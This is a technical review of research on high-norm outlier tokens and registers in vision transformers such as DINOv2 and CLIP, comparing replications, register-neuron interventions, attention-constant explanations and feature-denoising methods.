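Baxevanakis and colleagues ran the same three tests on several models, but defined outliers as the 2% of each model's output tokens with the highest norms, however large or small those norms were. The table gives each result as normal / outlier. Distance is the average error of the position prediction, in patches.

| Model | Position accuracy (%) | Distance | Pixel error | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
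|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-giant, original study | 41.7 / 22.8 | 0.79 / 5.09 | 18.38 / 25.23 | 65.8 / 69.0 |
| DINOv2-giant, replication | 45.48 / 7.60 | 0.67 / 7.41 | 337.20 / 926.34 | 50.04 / 68.33 |
| OpenCLIP-base | 6.76 / 8.19 | 3.87 / 6.38 | 572.54 / 983.69 | 59.22 / 69.48 |
| DeiT-III-medium | 7.53 / 7.05 | 4.29 / 3.88 | 801.07 / 1505.68 | 69.18 / 78.96 |
| DINOv2-small | 28.05 / 19.18 | 1.07 / 1.27 | 383.13 / 521.56 | 55.61 / 57.00 |

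For DINOv2-giant, the replication confirms all three findings, with larger gaps than in the original. It probably reports squared pixel errors, since the square root of 337.20 is 18.36, almost exactly the original figure for normal tokens. If so, its outliers have an error of about 30.4, compared with 25.23 in the original. The outliers still seem to hold some information about position. The probe's error was 7.41 patches, while guessing the centre of the grid every time would give an average error of 14.15 patches if outliers were spread evenly.

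The larger gap on ImageNet comes almost entirely from the normal tokens, since the outliers scored nearly the same in both studies. Baxevanakis and colleagues used only 200,000 ImageNet images. If the original classifier was trained on the full set of more than a million, the larger gap fits the idea that normal tokens need more examples.

Outliers also hold global information in OpenCLIP-base and DeiT-III-medium, where they score about ten percentage points higher than normal tokens. Their pixel errors are also much higher. The loss of position information is less clear in these models. In OpenCLIP-base, the probe identified the exact position of outliers more often than that of normal tokens, but its average error was larger for outliers. In DeiT-III-medium, its accuracy was slightly lower for outliers, but its average error was smaller.

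Baxevanakis and colleagues' results don't support their claim that position is harder to predict from outliers than from normal tokens in these models too. OpenCLIP-base contradicts the claim on accuracy, the measure they prefer to distance. The results are probably mixed because even normal tokens retain little position information. The probe found the right patch for less than 8% of normal tokens in either model, and Pawlowsky and colleagues also measured low position scores for models of these types. Outliers also appear more often in certain parts of the grid, so a probe could get some positions right just by guessing those parts.

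DINOv2-small serves as a control because it has no real outliers. Its longest tokens are barely better than the others at predicting the image class, but they are nine points worse on position and have a 36% higher pixel error. Baxevanakis and colleagues call the differences in position minor, but these differences still show that long tokens can score worse on local information without being outliers. The neighbour-similarity test may partly explain the pixel error, since the longest tokens in this model sit on patches that are less similar to their neighbours than average, and detailed patches are harder to reconstruct. A ten-point advantage in classification is therefore better evidence of outlier behaviour than a modest deficit in local information.

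### Fixed and percentage cutoffs

The choice of cutoff hardly matters in DINOv2-giant. If 2.37% of the tokens are outliers, counting only the 2% with the highest norms leaves about a sixth of the outliers in the normal group, too few to affect its average much.

In other models, the two rules can disagree completely. A fixed cutoff allows for a model to have no outliers, but the right value differs from model to model. Most norms in DeiT-III-small lie between 200 and 900, so a cutoff of 150 would label nearly every token an outlier. Ro and colleagues had to use cutoffs of 60 for CLIP ViT-B/16 and 100 for the larger CLIP models. A percentage cutoff needs no such adjustment, but it always selects the same share of tokens. In a model without outliers, it selects ordinary tokens with relatively high norms, and in a model where 5% of tokens are outliers, it would miss more than half of them.

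The main text of the replication lists DeiT-III-medium among the models with many artifacts, but according to its appendix, the final norm maps of five sample images contain no outliers. The "outliers" behind the model's mixed position results may therefore include many ordinary tokens.

The percentage rule probably also explains why Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, argue that outliers carry texture and background structure instead of global information. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each token's vector as a sum of a few learned directions called features, on tokens from layer 8 of DINOv2-small. They counted the 2.37% of patch tokens with the highest norms as outliers, using the share that Darcet and colleagues had measured in DINOv2-giant. No one has found distinct outliers in the output of DINOv2-small,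 so these were probably just ordinary tokens with higher norms.

The labelling method also favours the conclusion that outliers store local information. Varma and colleagues had a vision-language model describe the image patches on which each feature was most active. For an outlier over empty sky, the model would describe sky, even if the token identified an aircraft elsewhere in the picture. They cross-checked the labels by mapping the activations into CLIP's feature space, but the choice of model remains the larger problem. They acknowledge that their results may not hold for other layers and model sizes.

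### Does the network use the stored information?

Background patches can hold global information without having a high norm. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) found the patch token in each image whose direction is closest to that of the [CLS] token. In a ViT trained on ImageNet labels, this patch lay inside the box around the labelled object in 42.7% of images, compared with 68.4% for a convolutional network. Accuracy did not fall when they removed the half of the input patches most similar to [CLS], so the similarity can't have come from useful content in those patches themselves.

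Shi and colleagues attribute this to "lazy aggregation". Training rewards only a correct description of the whole image, and attention lets any patch receive information from any other, so the network spreads the object's meaning over the many background patches. On this view, high norms are a late symptom. In support of this, registers removed the high norms but left the score at 41.5%, and the original DINO scored only 45.3% despite having no high norms. However, similarity to [CLS] measures direction, not how much information a token holds. The classification results still suggest that, where outliers exist, global information is much easier to extract from them than from other patch tokens.

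*Beyond Semantics* offers evidence that outliers store global information, but the evidence is partly circular. Ro and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP and selected features whose activity moves when the crop shifts, which they interpret as a sign that a feature depends on the whole image. In CLIP ViT-B/16, the average activation of these features was 83.45 on outliers and 1.66 on other tokens. But outliers themselves move when the crop shifts, so any feature that is active mainly on outliers will be selected. Removing the selected features slightly raised ImageNet accuracy, from 74.82% to 75.54%, so a classifier trained on the patch tokens didn't need them.

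A rival explanation is that outliers provide the network with a constant. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that, in the Large versions of CLIP and DINOv2, fewer than four individual vector entries were far larger than all others. They occurred in specific channels of a few patch tokens, and their values were nearly the same for every image. Setting the two largest to zero in CLIP ViT-L sharply reduced ImageNet accuracy, but replacing them with their average values had almost no effect. The network therefore relies on these entries for a fixed value, which attention can use as a bias term, a constant added to every token's update.

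A constant can't identify an aircraft, so this explanation doesn't account for the classification results. The two findings are compatible if a few constant entries make the vector long while the remaining entries hold information about the image. It's less clear whether the model uses that information. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* describes an experiment on DINOv2-reg, where register tokens take over from outliers. Replacing every register at every layer with its average over 10,000 images changed ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points in any of the four model sizes. If outliers do the same job as registers, recognising ImageNet classes doesn't depend on what they store about a particular image.

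Tasks other than ImageNet classification might rely more on what these tokens store. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) trained a decoder to rebuild images from the four registers alone. It recovered some colour and texture but little of the objects or layout. The overall colour of a scene may matter little for naming an object in it. Varma and colleagues also found that replacing one register of DINOv2-small with its average barely changed the model's representation, but replacing two lowered its cosine similarity to the original by about half. ImageNet accuracy alone may therefore understate how much the rest of the network depends on these tokens.

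## How does a network make a high-norm token, and how do registers take over its role?

In the models studied most closely, a few MLP neurons turn an ordinary patch token into a high-norm outlier. Making those neurons act on a different token moves the outlier there, even if that token doesn't represent any part of the image. A register is an extra token of this kind, available to hold the outlier from the start of training. It is less clear why the network needs a high-norm token. Researchers have proposed that the token stores global information, that it supplies attention with a constant, and that its direction is determined by the weights alone.

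### A few neurons write the large vector

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues worked mainly with OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, which has 12 layers. They measured the largest patch norm after every attention block and every MLP block, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. This norm jumped after the MLP of layer 6. The [CLS] token's attention weights on single patches became very large only after that jump. A token that draws a large share of attention regardless of its content is called an attention sink. Since the sinks appear after the large norms, the norms are more likely to cause the sinks than the reverse.

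An MLP block can produce such a jump because its output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors. For patch $i$ in layer $\ell$,

$$\mathbf{m}_\ell^i = \sum_n a_{\ell,n}^i\,\mathbf{w}_{\ell,n} + \mathbf{b}_\ell$$

where $a_{\ell,n}^i$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on that patch (its value after the nonlinearity), $\mathbf{w}_{\ell,n}$ is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, and $\mathbf{b}_\ell$ is a constant. A neuron always writes in the same direction, and only the amount varies. If several neurons with similar output vectors are very active on one patch, their contributions add up to a long vector.

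Jiang and colleagues found that in layer 6, most neurons were close to zero on the strongest outlier, and fewer than ten were consistently very active there. The activation maps of three of these active neurons matched the positions of all the outliers in an image, including the weaker ones. The researchers called such neurons register neurons. The ones they plotted from layer 5 had output vectors with large entries in the same few channels, unlike randomly chosen neurons.

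DINOv2-large has the same mechanism at a different depth. Outliers appear after the MLP of layer 17 of 24, and fewer than 25 neurons stand out. The largest norms drop in the last layer, so Jiang and colleagues located the outliers in the second-to-last layer. The drop may also be why Baxevanakis and colleagues found so few outliers in this model's output. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that high-norm tokens in SigLIP2-B, an image–text model, appear only in the last few layers, most strongly in the second-to-last. The depth at which outliers first appear varies widely, even between models of the same size.

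### Finding the neurons and moving the outlier

The method for finding register neurons needs no training:

1. In each of $M$ images, find the set $O_m$ of outlier patches, whose norm exceeds a threshold (75 for OpenCLIP, 150 for DINOv2-large).
2. For every neuron up to a chosen layer, average its activation over those patches and then over the images:

$$\bar{a}_{\ell,n} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|O_m|}\sum_{i\in O_m} a_{\ell,n}^i$$

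3. Keep the neurons with the highest averages (10 for OpenCLIP, 45 for DINOv2-large).

In OpenCLIP, the search stops at layer 5, before the outliers appear. Some neurons in these earlier layers are already active at the positions where outliers later appear, and changing these neurons also changes the activations in layer 6.

To move the outliers to a token $t$, Jiang and colleagues take each register neuron's highest activation over all tokens, copy it to $t$, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else:

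$$\tilde{a}_{\ell,n}^i = \begin{cases}\max_j a_{\ell,n}^j & \text{if } i = t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The rest of the forward pass runs as usual. When $t$ was a random patch, that patch acquired the high norm and the [CLS] attention, and the other patches lost theirs. Editing the same number of random neurons had little effect, even when those neurons received the register neurons' high activations. The effect therefore depends on the register neurons' output vectors as well as the size of the activations. This intervention provides causal evidence, which the correlation between neurons and outliers could not.

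Jiang and colleagues also tested what happens to a patch's own content when an outlier is moved onto it. CLIP often misclassifies a photograph when someone writes a misleading word on it. Moving the outliers onto the patches that contained the text cut the success rate of this attack from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as covering the text in the image (7.6%). CLIP itself had largely stopped responding to the text, whereas linear probes can only show that local information is hard to read from an outlier.

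Removing the outliers lowers accuracy. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to zero without moving their activations to another token, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. Zero-shot classification compares the image's vector with text vectors for the class names, so there is no trained classifier that could adapt to the change. The network depends on something the outliers provide, even though they are a nuisance in the feature map.

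These findings don't explain why the neurons respond to one patch of sky and not to the patch next to it. Jiang and colleagues studied only neurons, and they acknowledge that attention layers or position embeddings may also contribute.

### Registers learned during training

Darcet and colleagues add registers to the sequence after the patch embedding layer, where the [CLS] token is also added. Each register starts as a learned vector that is the same for every image, so it initially carries no information about the image. It passes through all the attention and MLP blocks like any other token. At the output, the model discards the registers and keeps only the [CLS] and patch tokens, in both training and use. A register can therefore affect the result only through other tokens that attend to it. Memory Transformers, an earlier design for language tasks, also used such extra tokens.

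Darcet and colleagues trained three kinds of model with and without registers. The table lists each result as without / with registers. Depth error is the root-mean-square error on NYUd, a dataset of indoor scenes, and lower is better.

| Model | ADE20k segmentation (mIoU) | Depth error | VOC 2007 object discovery (CorLoc) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III-base | 38.9 / 39.1 | 0.511 / 0.512 | 11.7 / 27.1 |
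| OpenCLIP-base | 26.6 / 26.7 | 0.702 / 0.661 | 38.8 / 37.1 |
| DINOv2-large | 46.6 / 47.9 | 0.378 / 0.366 | 35.3 / 55.4 |

High-norm patch tokens disappeared from the output of all three models. Registers improve linear probing only a little. They greatly improve object discovery in two of the models but make it slightly worse in OpenCLIP. Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on OpenCLIP's values, and their maps show outliers in its keys and queries but not in its values. The linear layer that computes the values apparently filters the outliers out, so registers had none to remove there.

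One register is enough to remove the visible artifacts. Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2-large with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers, and the first register brought most of the gain on segmentation and depth estimation. Performance on those tasks seemed to peak at a certain number of registers, while ImageNet accuracy improved as the number grew. They settled on four, which add less than 2% to the computation, compared with about 6% for sixteen.

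Registers also take over the outliers' properties. In a DINOv2 model with four registers, all the unusually high norms are in the registers. On the Aircraft dataset, a classifier trained on a single outlier token reached 73.3% accuracy in a model without registers, and one trained on the register of a one-register model reached 71.1%. Classifiers trained on normal patches scored about 15% in both models, and the local information in those patches hardly changed either. Registers therefore seem to relocate the outliers and leave the other patch tokens mostly unchanged.

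### Registers added at test time

If a few neurons control where outliers appear, researchers can add a register to a trained model without retraining it. Jiang and colleagues append one extra token, initialized to zeros, and move the activations of the register neurons into this "test-time register". Initializing the token with random values or the average patch token gave nearly identical results, probably because the large activations dominate its other contents.

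They compared the public DINOv2-large with the version trained with four registers, and with the original after adding one test-time register.

| Test | No registers | Trained registers | Test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, linear probe (%) | 86.3 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| ADE20k segmentation (mIoU) | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| NYU depth error | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 |
| VOC 2007 object discovery (CorLoc) | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 |
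| VOC 2012 object discovery (CorLoc) | 36.8 | 60.2 | 57.9 |
| COCO 20k object discovery (CorLoc) | 25.4 | 42.3 | 41.9 |

The last column is the most informative because it uses the same weights as the first, whereas a model trained with registers comes from a separate training run and may differ for other reasons. On VOC 2007, the test-time register gains 21.6 points, compared with 24.0 for trained registers, so the outliers themselves must account for most of DINOv2's poor object discovery. Each object-discovery score is the best of twelve results, from keys, queries and values in each of the last four layers. In OpenCLIP, the test-time register raised the VOC 2007 score only from 30.8 to 30.9, in line with what Darcet and colleagues found for trained registers.

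The test-time register also collects information about the whole image. A linear probe on it reached 84.5% on ImageNet, the same as a probe on an outlier token, compared with 83.1% for a trained register and 73.3% for a central patch. However, Jiang and colleagues did not compare it with an extra token that receives no register-neuron activations, so any spare token might collect some of this information.

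Adding more test-time registers changes little. The last attention layer's updates to the other tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.985 between the versions with one and five registers. Trained registers are less interchangeable. Jiang and colleagues merged the four registers of DINOv2-large into one by keeping the entry with the largest absolute value in each channel. The merged register's contribution to the other tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.834 to that of the original four. Holding a few large entries therefore explains much, but not all, of what trained registers do in that layer.

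### A constant for attention

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues describe how an outlier token's few very large entries, or massive activations, can supply attention with a constant. Their evidence comes mostly from language models. The process begins when the normalisation before each attention block divides the token by the standard deviation of its entries.

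If a token has 1,024 entries of typical size 1, raising one entry to 300 makes its norm about ten times larger, roughly as in DINOv2-giant. The standard deviation of its entries rises from about 1 to 9.4. After normalisation, the large entry is about 32 and the others have shrunk to about 0.1. Tokens with the same large entry are therefore much the same, whatever their other entries contain, and so are the keys and values computed from them.

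In the language models, Sun and colleagues found that the dot products between ordinary tokens' queries and keys were often negative, while those with the keys of massive-activation tokens were slightly positive. After the softmax, these few tokens receive most of the attention. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of such tokens and $p_i^k$ is the weight that token $k$ gives to token $i$, the attention output splits into two sums:

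$$\sum_{i} p_i^k\mathbf{v}_i = \sum_{i\in\mathcal{C}} p_i^k\mathbf{v}_i + \sum_{i\notin\mathcal{C}} p_i^k\mathbf{v}_i$$

The first sum was nearly identical for all tokens and very similar across different texts, so it works as a constant.

If that is the purpose of massive activations, a network that has such a constant built in should not develop them. Sun and colleagues tested this by giving every attention head of the language model GPT-2 a learned extra key $\mathbf{k}'$ and value $\mathbf{v}'$:

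$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{Q}\,[\mathbf{K}^\top\;\mathbf{k}']}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}\mathbf{V}\\ \mathbf{v}'^\top\end{bmatrix}$$

The model trained equally well and developed no massive activations. Fixing $\mathbf{k}'$ and $\mathbf{v}'$ at zero did not remove the massive activations. That version lets a head send its attention to a place that contributes nothing, which was apparently not enough to prevent them in this model. Adding a learned token at the start of the text did not prevent them either. A register is the same kind of extra token, so this result fits the observation that registers relocate large norms rather than remove them.

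For vision transformers, the best evidence comes from a similar edit by Jiang and colleagues. They silenced the register neurons in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and gave each attention head a fixed extra key and value, averaged from a test-time register over 1,000 images. Zero-shot accuracy returned from 55.6% to its original 71.3%, and no high-norm tokens remained in any layer. A constant can therefore fully replace the outliers for this task. But the result covers only classification, and a task that depends on the details of a scene might need more than a constant.

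The same interpretation fits models with trained registers. In DINOv2-reg giant, Sun and colleagues found massive activations only in the third of the four registers. That register also received most of the [CLS] token's attention in the last layer. MAE has a dummy token that works like a register under one fine-tuning method. Replacing that token with its average at every layer left ImageNet accuracy unchanged in three model sizes.

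Varma and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the registers of DINOv2-small and measured how removing features changed the model's representation. Removing the five most active features reduced the representation's cosine similarity to the original by 48.17%, and removing the five least active reduced it by 47.05%. The two drops are so similar that the meaning of the features can hardly explain them, so the ablation is weak evidence that registers depend on rich content. Varma and colleagues conclude that both edits exceed what the register system can tolerate. A simpler possibility is that replacing the registers with the autoencoder's imperfect copies caused most of the drop before any feature was removed. The copies had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 to the originals and could easily have the wrong constant.

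If attention needs a constant, designers can supply it without extra tokens. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists gates on the attention output and modified versions of the softmax as ways to prevent outliers. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that the developers of DINOv3 compared registers with attention biases and a gating method, and chose registers.

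### A direction fixed by the weights

Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024), in *SINDER*, first examined the direction of the outliers. In DINOv2-giant, over 500 ImageNet images, outlier tokens had an average norm of 434.0, compared with 57.6 for normal tokens. The average angle between outliers in the same image was 3.1 degrees, compared with 72.8 degrees over all pairs of patch tokens. When they averaged the outliers within each image, the angle between the averages of different images was 5.5 degrees. They concluded that the outliers contain essentially no information about the input, and that their direction should be predictable from the weights.

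Their prediction treats the network as a chain of matrices. They assume that the input is a single token, so the softmax always equals one and attention reduces to a linear map. They ignore the division in the normalisation step, and approximate the nonlinear part of each MLP by fitting a matrix to its outputs for 100,000 random inputs. If $\mathbf{A}_\ell$ and $\mathbf{C}_\ell$ are the resulting matrices for the attention and MLP blocks, one layer multiplies the token by

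$$\mathbf{E}_\ell = (\mathbf{I} + \mathbf{C}_\ell)(\mathbf{I} + \mathbf{A}_\ell)$$

and all layers up to $\ell$ multiply it by $\mathbf{G}_\ell = \mathbf{E}_\ell\mathbf{E}_{\ell-1}\cdots\mathbf{E}_0$, apart from constant terms. For any matrix, there is one input direction that it stretches the most. The direction of the resulting output is the leading left singular vector, and the stretching factor is the leading singular value. Repeated stretching pulls most vectors towards one direction and makes them longer.

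Although $\mathbf{G}_\ell$ is a crude approximation, its leading left singular vector was very close to the direction of the real outliers after layer 20. Wang and colleagues also reduced the number and size of the outliers by capping the singular values of the network's linear layers, but low caps seemed to corrupt the meaning of the features.

The theory predicts the direction of an outlier token, but not which tokens become outliers. A single matrix acts on all tokens alike, so its leading direction alone can't explain why about 2% of tokens grow much longer than the rest. Register neurons could explain this, because they are highly active on some patches and not on others. Their output vectors share a few large channels, so their outputs have nearly the same direction each time. The singular vector and the register neurons may be two descriptions of the same weights, but neither group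 tested this.

Wang and colleagues used the predicted direction to repair the model. Their method finds tokens that align unusually well with that direction and trains the network to move each one towards a weighted average of its neighbours. The training changes only the singular values of the weight matrices in the ten layers before the first one with defects. It used 30,000 ImageNet images and took about six hours on one GPU.

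On ADE20k segmentation, a linear probe scored 48.83 mIoU with the original DINOv2-giant, 49.03 with the version trained with registers, and 51.11 with the repaired model. Depth error with a linear probe was 0.370, 0.367 and 0.337 respectively, but with a more complex decoder the repaired model was slightly worse than both others. Its ImageNet accuracy with a linear probe was 86.29%, down from 86.53% for the original. The repaired model's advantage over registers may not come only from removing outliers, since training a network to make tokens resemble their neighbours could itself improve segmentation. Still, the small loss on ImageNet suggests that a network can do without high-norm tokens if its weights can adjust.

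### How a nearly constant vector can describe an image

Wang and colleagues concluded that outliers are the same for every image, while Darcet and colleagues could identify aircraft models from them. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, showed how both can be true. They examined the register with the highest norm in DINOv2-reg giant, just before the last layer. It looks nearly constant, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, but a few extreme channels determine almost all of that number. The normalisation before attention scales those channels down, and the linear maps that produce keys and values can give them little or no weight and use the rest, as can a linear probe.

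The measurements of Wang and colleagues also contradict the claim that outliers carry no information about the input. Outliers can differ substantially even when the angle between them is small, since two vectors of length 434 at an angle of 5.5 degrees are about 42 apart, almost three quarters of the length of a normal token. If these differences were unrelated to the image, the average outliers of different images would be closer to each other than individual outliers from the same image are, but they were farther apart.

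The accounts mostly describe different properties of the same token. Register neurons write a long vector in an almost fixed direction, attention uses it as a constant, and the vector's smaller entries hold information about the image. It is a separate question why this behaviour starts during training. Shi and colleagues' "lazy aggregation" could explain why global information collects in background tokens, but it doesn't explain why a few of those tokens have such large norms.

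### When global features bypass the patches

Registers clean up the [CLS] token's attention map, but in large models the map may no longer show where the [CLS] token gets its information. With registers, the attention output for [CLS] has two parts:

$$\mathbf{o}_{\mathrm{cls}} = \sum_{i\in\mathrm{patches}} A_i\mathbf{v}_i + \sum_{j\in\mathrm{registers}} A_j\mathbf{v}_j$$

The attention map shows only the weights in the first sum. Lappe and Giese measured both parts in the last layer of four sizes of DINOv2-reg, using photographs from the COCO dataset. Most of the attention went to patches in the small and base models, but more went to the registers in the large and giant models. For some images, almost none of the giant model's attention went to patches.

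They then computed the attention output from only the patches or only the registers, and compared each with the full output using centred kernel alignment, which is high when the same pairs of images are similar in both sets of vectors. In the small and base models, the patch-only output matched the full one almost perfectly. The match weakened with model size, and in the giant model the register-only output was closer to the full one. A classifier trained on the full output also performed poorly on the patch-only output of the two larger models. In one example from the giant model, the attention map looked clean but wasn't useful for understanding the image's global features, since the patch-only output had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 to the full output.

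This seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding that replacing every register with its average hardly affects ImageNet accuracy. One explanation is that Lappe and Giese left out the skip connection, which carries the previous [CLS] token past the attention block and adds it to the output. In DINOv2-giant without registers, they found that this earlier [CLS] token dominates the sum and is already very similar to the final one. If the same holds with registers, the last attention layer makes only small corrections, and their source matters little for classification. The network may also use the patches instead when the registers hold only averages. Registers would then normally carry information about the image but not be needed to recognise ImageNet classes.

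Because of the skip connection, the decoupling can also occur without registers. In DINOv2-large and DINOv2-giant without registers, the patch-only output again matched the full output poorly. Lappe and Giese suspect that large models have more capacity than the training task requires, so they finish most of the global description before the last layer and store it in whichever tokens are available, whether background patches, registers or the [CLS] token itself.

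Lappe and Giese recommend building future models without registers and without a [CLS] token in the hidden layers, and preventing outliers by regularising the patch tokens directly, as Wang and colleagues do. Shi and colleagues keep the [CLS] token but select which patch features it receives, and report improvements on 12 benchmarks. Lappe and Giese's recommendation could make models perform worse, because earlier research links simple last-layer representations to better performance. They did not train a model to test whether forcing global features to come from the patches would reduce accuracy on whole-image tasks.

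## How is position-tied noise removed from a trained model?

Position-tied noise runs through every patch token, so researchers remove it by separating it from the image content. Some methods shift the content across the patch grid and keep the part of the features that moves with it. Others find the directions in feature space that encode position and remove them. High-norm outliers are confined to individual tokens, so researchers can move them elsewhere by redirecting a few neurons.

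### Fitting 768 crops of one image

Yang and colleagues start with a frozen model and a single image. They take 768 random crops, each between 0.1 and 0.5 of the size of the image, mirror about half of them, resize them all to the model's input size and store the output patch tokens. A model with 14-pixel patches gets inputs of 518 × 518 pixels, or a 37 × 37 grid, so one image yields about a million vectors. Three learned parts have to account for these vectors, one for each term of the $f + g + h$ decomposition:

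- The semantic field $\mathcal{F}$ is a small network that takes a point $u$ in the original image and returns a feature vector. It receives no information about where the point lies within a crop.
- The artifact field $\mathcal{G}$ is a table with one learned vector for each grid position $i$, and all crops share it.
- The residual predictor $h$ is a three-layer network that takes the raw output token and returns a correction $\hat\Delta$.

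The first two parts can only be told apart because the crops move. A single view gives one vector per patch, and any split of that vector between $\mathcal{F}$ and $\mathcal{G}$ would fit. Suppose that a dog's ear at point $u$ falls on grid position $i$ in one crop and on position $j$ in another. Leaving out the residual, the two outputs differ by

$$\big(\mathcal{F}(u) + \mathcal{G}(i)\big) - \big(\mathcal{F}(u) + \mathcal{G}(j)\big) = \mathcal{G}(i) - \mathcal{G}(j)$$

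which no longer depends on the dog. Likewise, if two crops place different content at the same grid position, their outputs differ only by the content. Hundreds of overlapping crops link all the positions together, and this fixes both fields up to the constant vector that can always move between them.

For the fit itself, let $\mathbf{y}$ be the model's output for a patch, $\hat{\mathbf{y}}' = \mathcal{F}(u) + \mathcal{G}(i)$ the part that the two fields explain, and $\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \hat{\mathbf{y}}' + \mathrm{sg}(\hat\Delta)$ the full reconstruction. The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training treats the quantity inside it as a constant. The loss has three terms:

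$$\mathcal{L}_{distance} = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{y}, \hat{\mathbf{y}}) + \lVert\mathbf{y} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}\rVert_2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{residual} = \lVert\mathrm{sg}(\mathbf{y} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}') - \hat\Delta\rVert_2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{sparsity} = \lVert\hat\Delta\rVert_1$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{recon} = \mathcal{L}_{distance} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{residual} + 0.02\,\mathcal{L}_{sparsity}$$

The distance term makes the reconstruction match the real output in direction and length. The residual term trains $h$ to predict whatever the two fields leave unexplained, and the sparsity term keeps the corrections from $h$ small.

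Because $h$ takes the raw output as input, it could copy that output and leave nothing for the two fields to fit. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues train only the fields for the first half of the 20,000 steps, using the distance term alone. They then freeze $\mathcal{G}$ and train $\mathcal{F}$ and $h$ together on the full loss. This takes 100 to 160 seconds and produces a clean feature map, $\mathcal{F}$, for this one image.

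The fit treats a patch's features as independent of the rest of the crop, which is only roughly true. Attention draws information from everything in view, so a patch on a dog's ear can have different features in a tight crop of the ear than in a crop that shows more of the dog. $\mathcal{F}$ is therefore a compromise between crops, none of which shows the whole image.

### How much comes from averaging

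Fitting one vector to many views of the same content is already a form of averaging, so Yang and colleagues tested how much the artifact field adds beyond averaging alone. They used DINOv2-base and a segmentation test with no trained layer. For each training image, they averaged the features inside each labelled region and stored the averages. They then assigned each pixel of a validation image a class based on its 20 nearest stored vectors. The scores are for PASCAL VOC 2012.

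| Parts used in the fit | mIoU |
|---|---|
| None (raw features) | 65.35 |
| $\mathcal{F}$ | 67.81 |
| $\mathcal{F}$ and $\mathcal{G}$ | 70.82 |
| $\mathcal{F}$, $\mathcal{G}$ and the residual | 70.94 |

Of the 5.59-point gain, 2.46 points come from $\mathcal{F}$ alone, 3.01 from adding the artifact field and 0.12 from the residual. Averaging over crops, without modeling the artifact, therefore achieves a little under half of the improvement.

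Averaging works because the same content appears at many grid positions and picks up a different part of the noise pattern at each, so the noise partly cancels. It cancels less well near the borders, because a point close to the left edge of the image always falls near the left edge of a crop or, after mirroring, near the right edge. An explicit artifact field can correct for this, which may be one reason it helps.

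Some of the gain from averaging may come from magnification rather than from removing noise. The crops are enlarged, so small objects cover more patches than they do in a single pass over the whole image. The ablation doesn't separate the two effects.

### A denoiser for new images

Two minutes per image is too slow for a running application. Yang and colleagues also found that maps denoised one at a time are less consistent with each other. The free constant may contribute, since each image's fit can divide it differently between $\mathcal{F}$ and $\mathcal{G}$.

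In the second stage, they therefore train a network $D$ to predict the clean map from the raw one in a single pass, with the loss

$$1 - \cos\big(D(\mathbf{y}), \mathcal{F}\big) + \lVert D(\mathbf{y}) - \mathcal{F}\rVert_2$$

$D$ is one transformer block with its own learned position embeddings, which it adds to the vision transformer's output. It has about 8% as many parameters as a base-size model. $D$ is trained on 10,000 denoised images from PASCAL VOC 2007 and 2012, excluding the validation images. Denoising them one at a time would take 280 to 440 hours, but the work runs in parallel. Training $D$ takes about two hours on eight GPUs. The original network stays frozen, so users can switch the denoiser off.

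The table shows linear-probe results before / after denoising for base-size models without registers. The depth score is the percentage of pixels where the predicted and true distances differ by a factor of less than 1.25.

| Model | VOC 2012 (mIoU) | ADE20k (mIoU) | NYU depth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 63.00 / 66.22 | 31.03 / 32.40 | 73.19 / 73.53 |
| DeiT-III | 70.62 / 73.36 | 32.73 / 36.57 | 72.16 / 71.36 |
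| EVA-02 | 71.52 / 73.15 | 37.45 / 37.87 | 63.68 / 68.52 |
| CLIP | 77.78 / 79.01 | 40.51 / 41.10 | 73.95 / 74.61 |
| DINOv2 | 83.60 / 84.84 | 47.29 / 48.66 | 86.88 / 87.58 |

Segmentation improves in every case. Depth estimation improves in most cases, but DeiT-III gets slightly worse, and DINO's average relative error rises from 0.1701 to 0.1731 even though its score in the table goes up. Chen and colleagues later ran the method on DINOv2-base and measured a similar gain on ADE20k, from 47.82 to 48.86.

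Yang and colleagues also point out that the denoised base model beats the much larger DINOv2-giant on VOC 2012, where Oquab and colleagues reported 83.0 for the giant. But Yang and colleagues measured 83.60 for the base model even without denoising, so the two groups' probes probably differ, and the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of denoising.

DINO has very few visible artifacts, yet it gains the most from denoising on VOC 2012 and as much as DINOv2 on ADE20k. The denoiser may be removing the smooth positional ramps that Pawlowsky and colleagues measured in DINO. Or the gain may come from the extra trained block and from targets that average over hundreds of enlarged views. There is some evidence that the extra block and averaging don't explain the whole gain, at least for the models tested. In a control experiment, a denoiser trained on targets from $\mathcal{F}$ alone beat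 the raw features but fell short of the full method.

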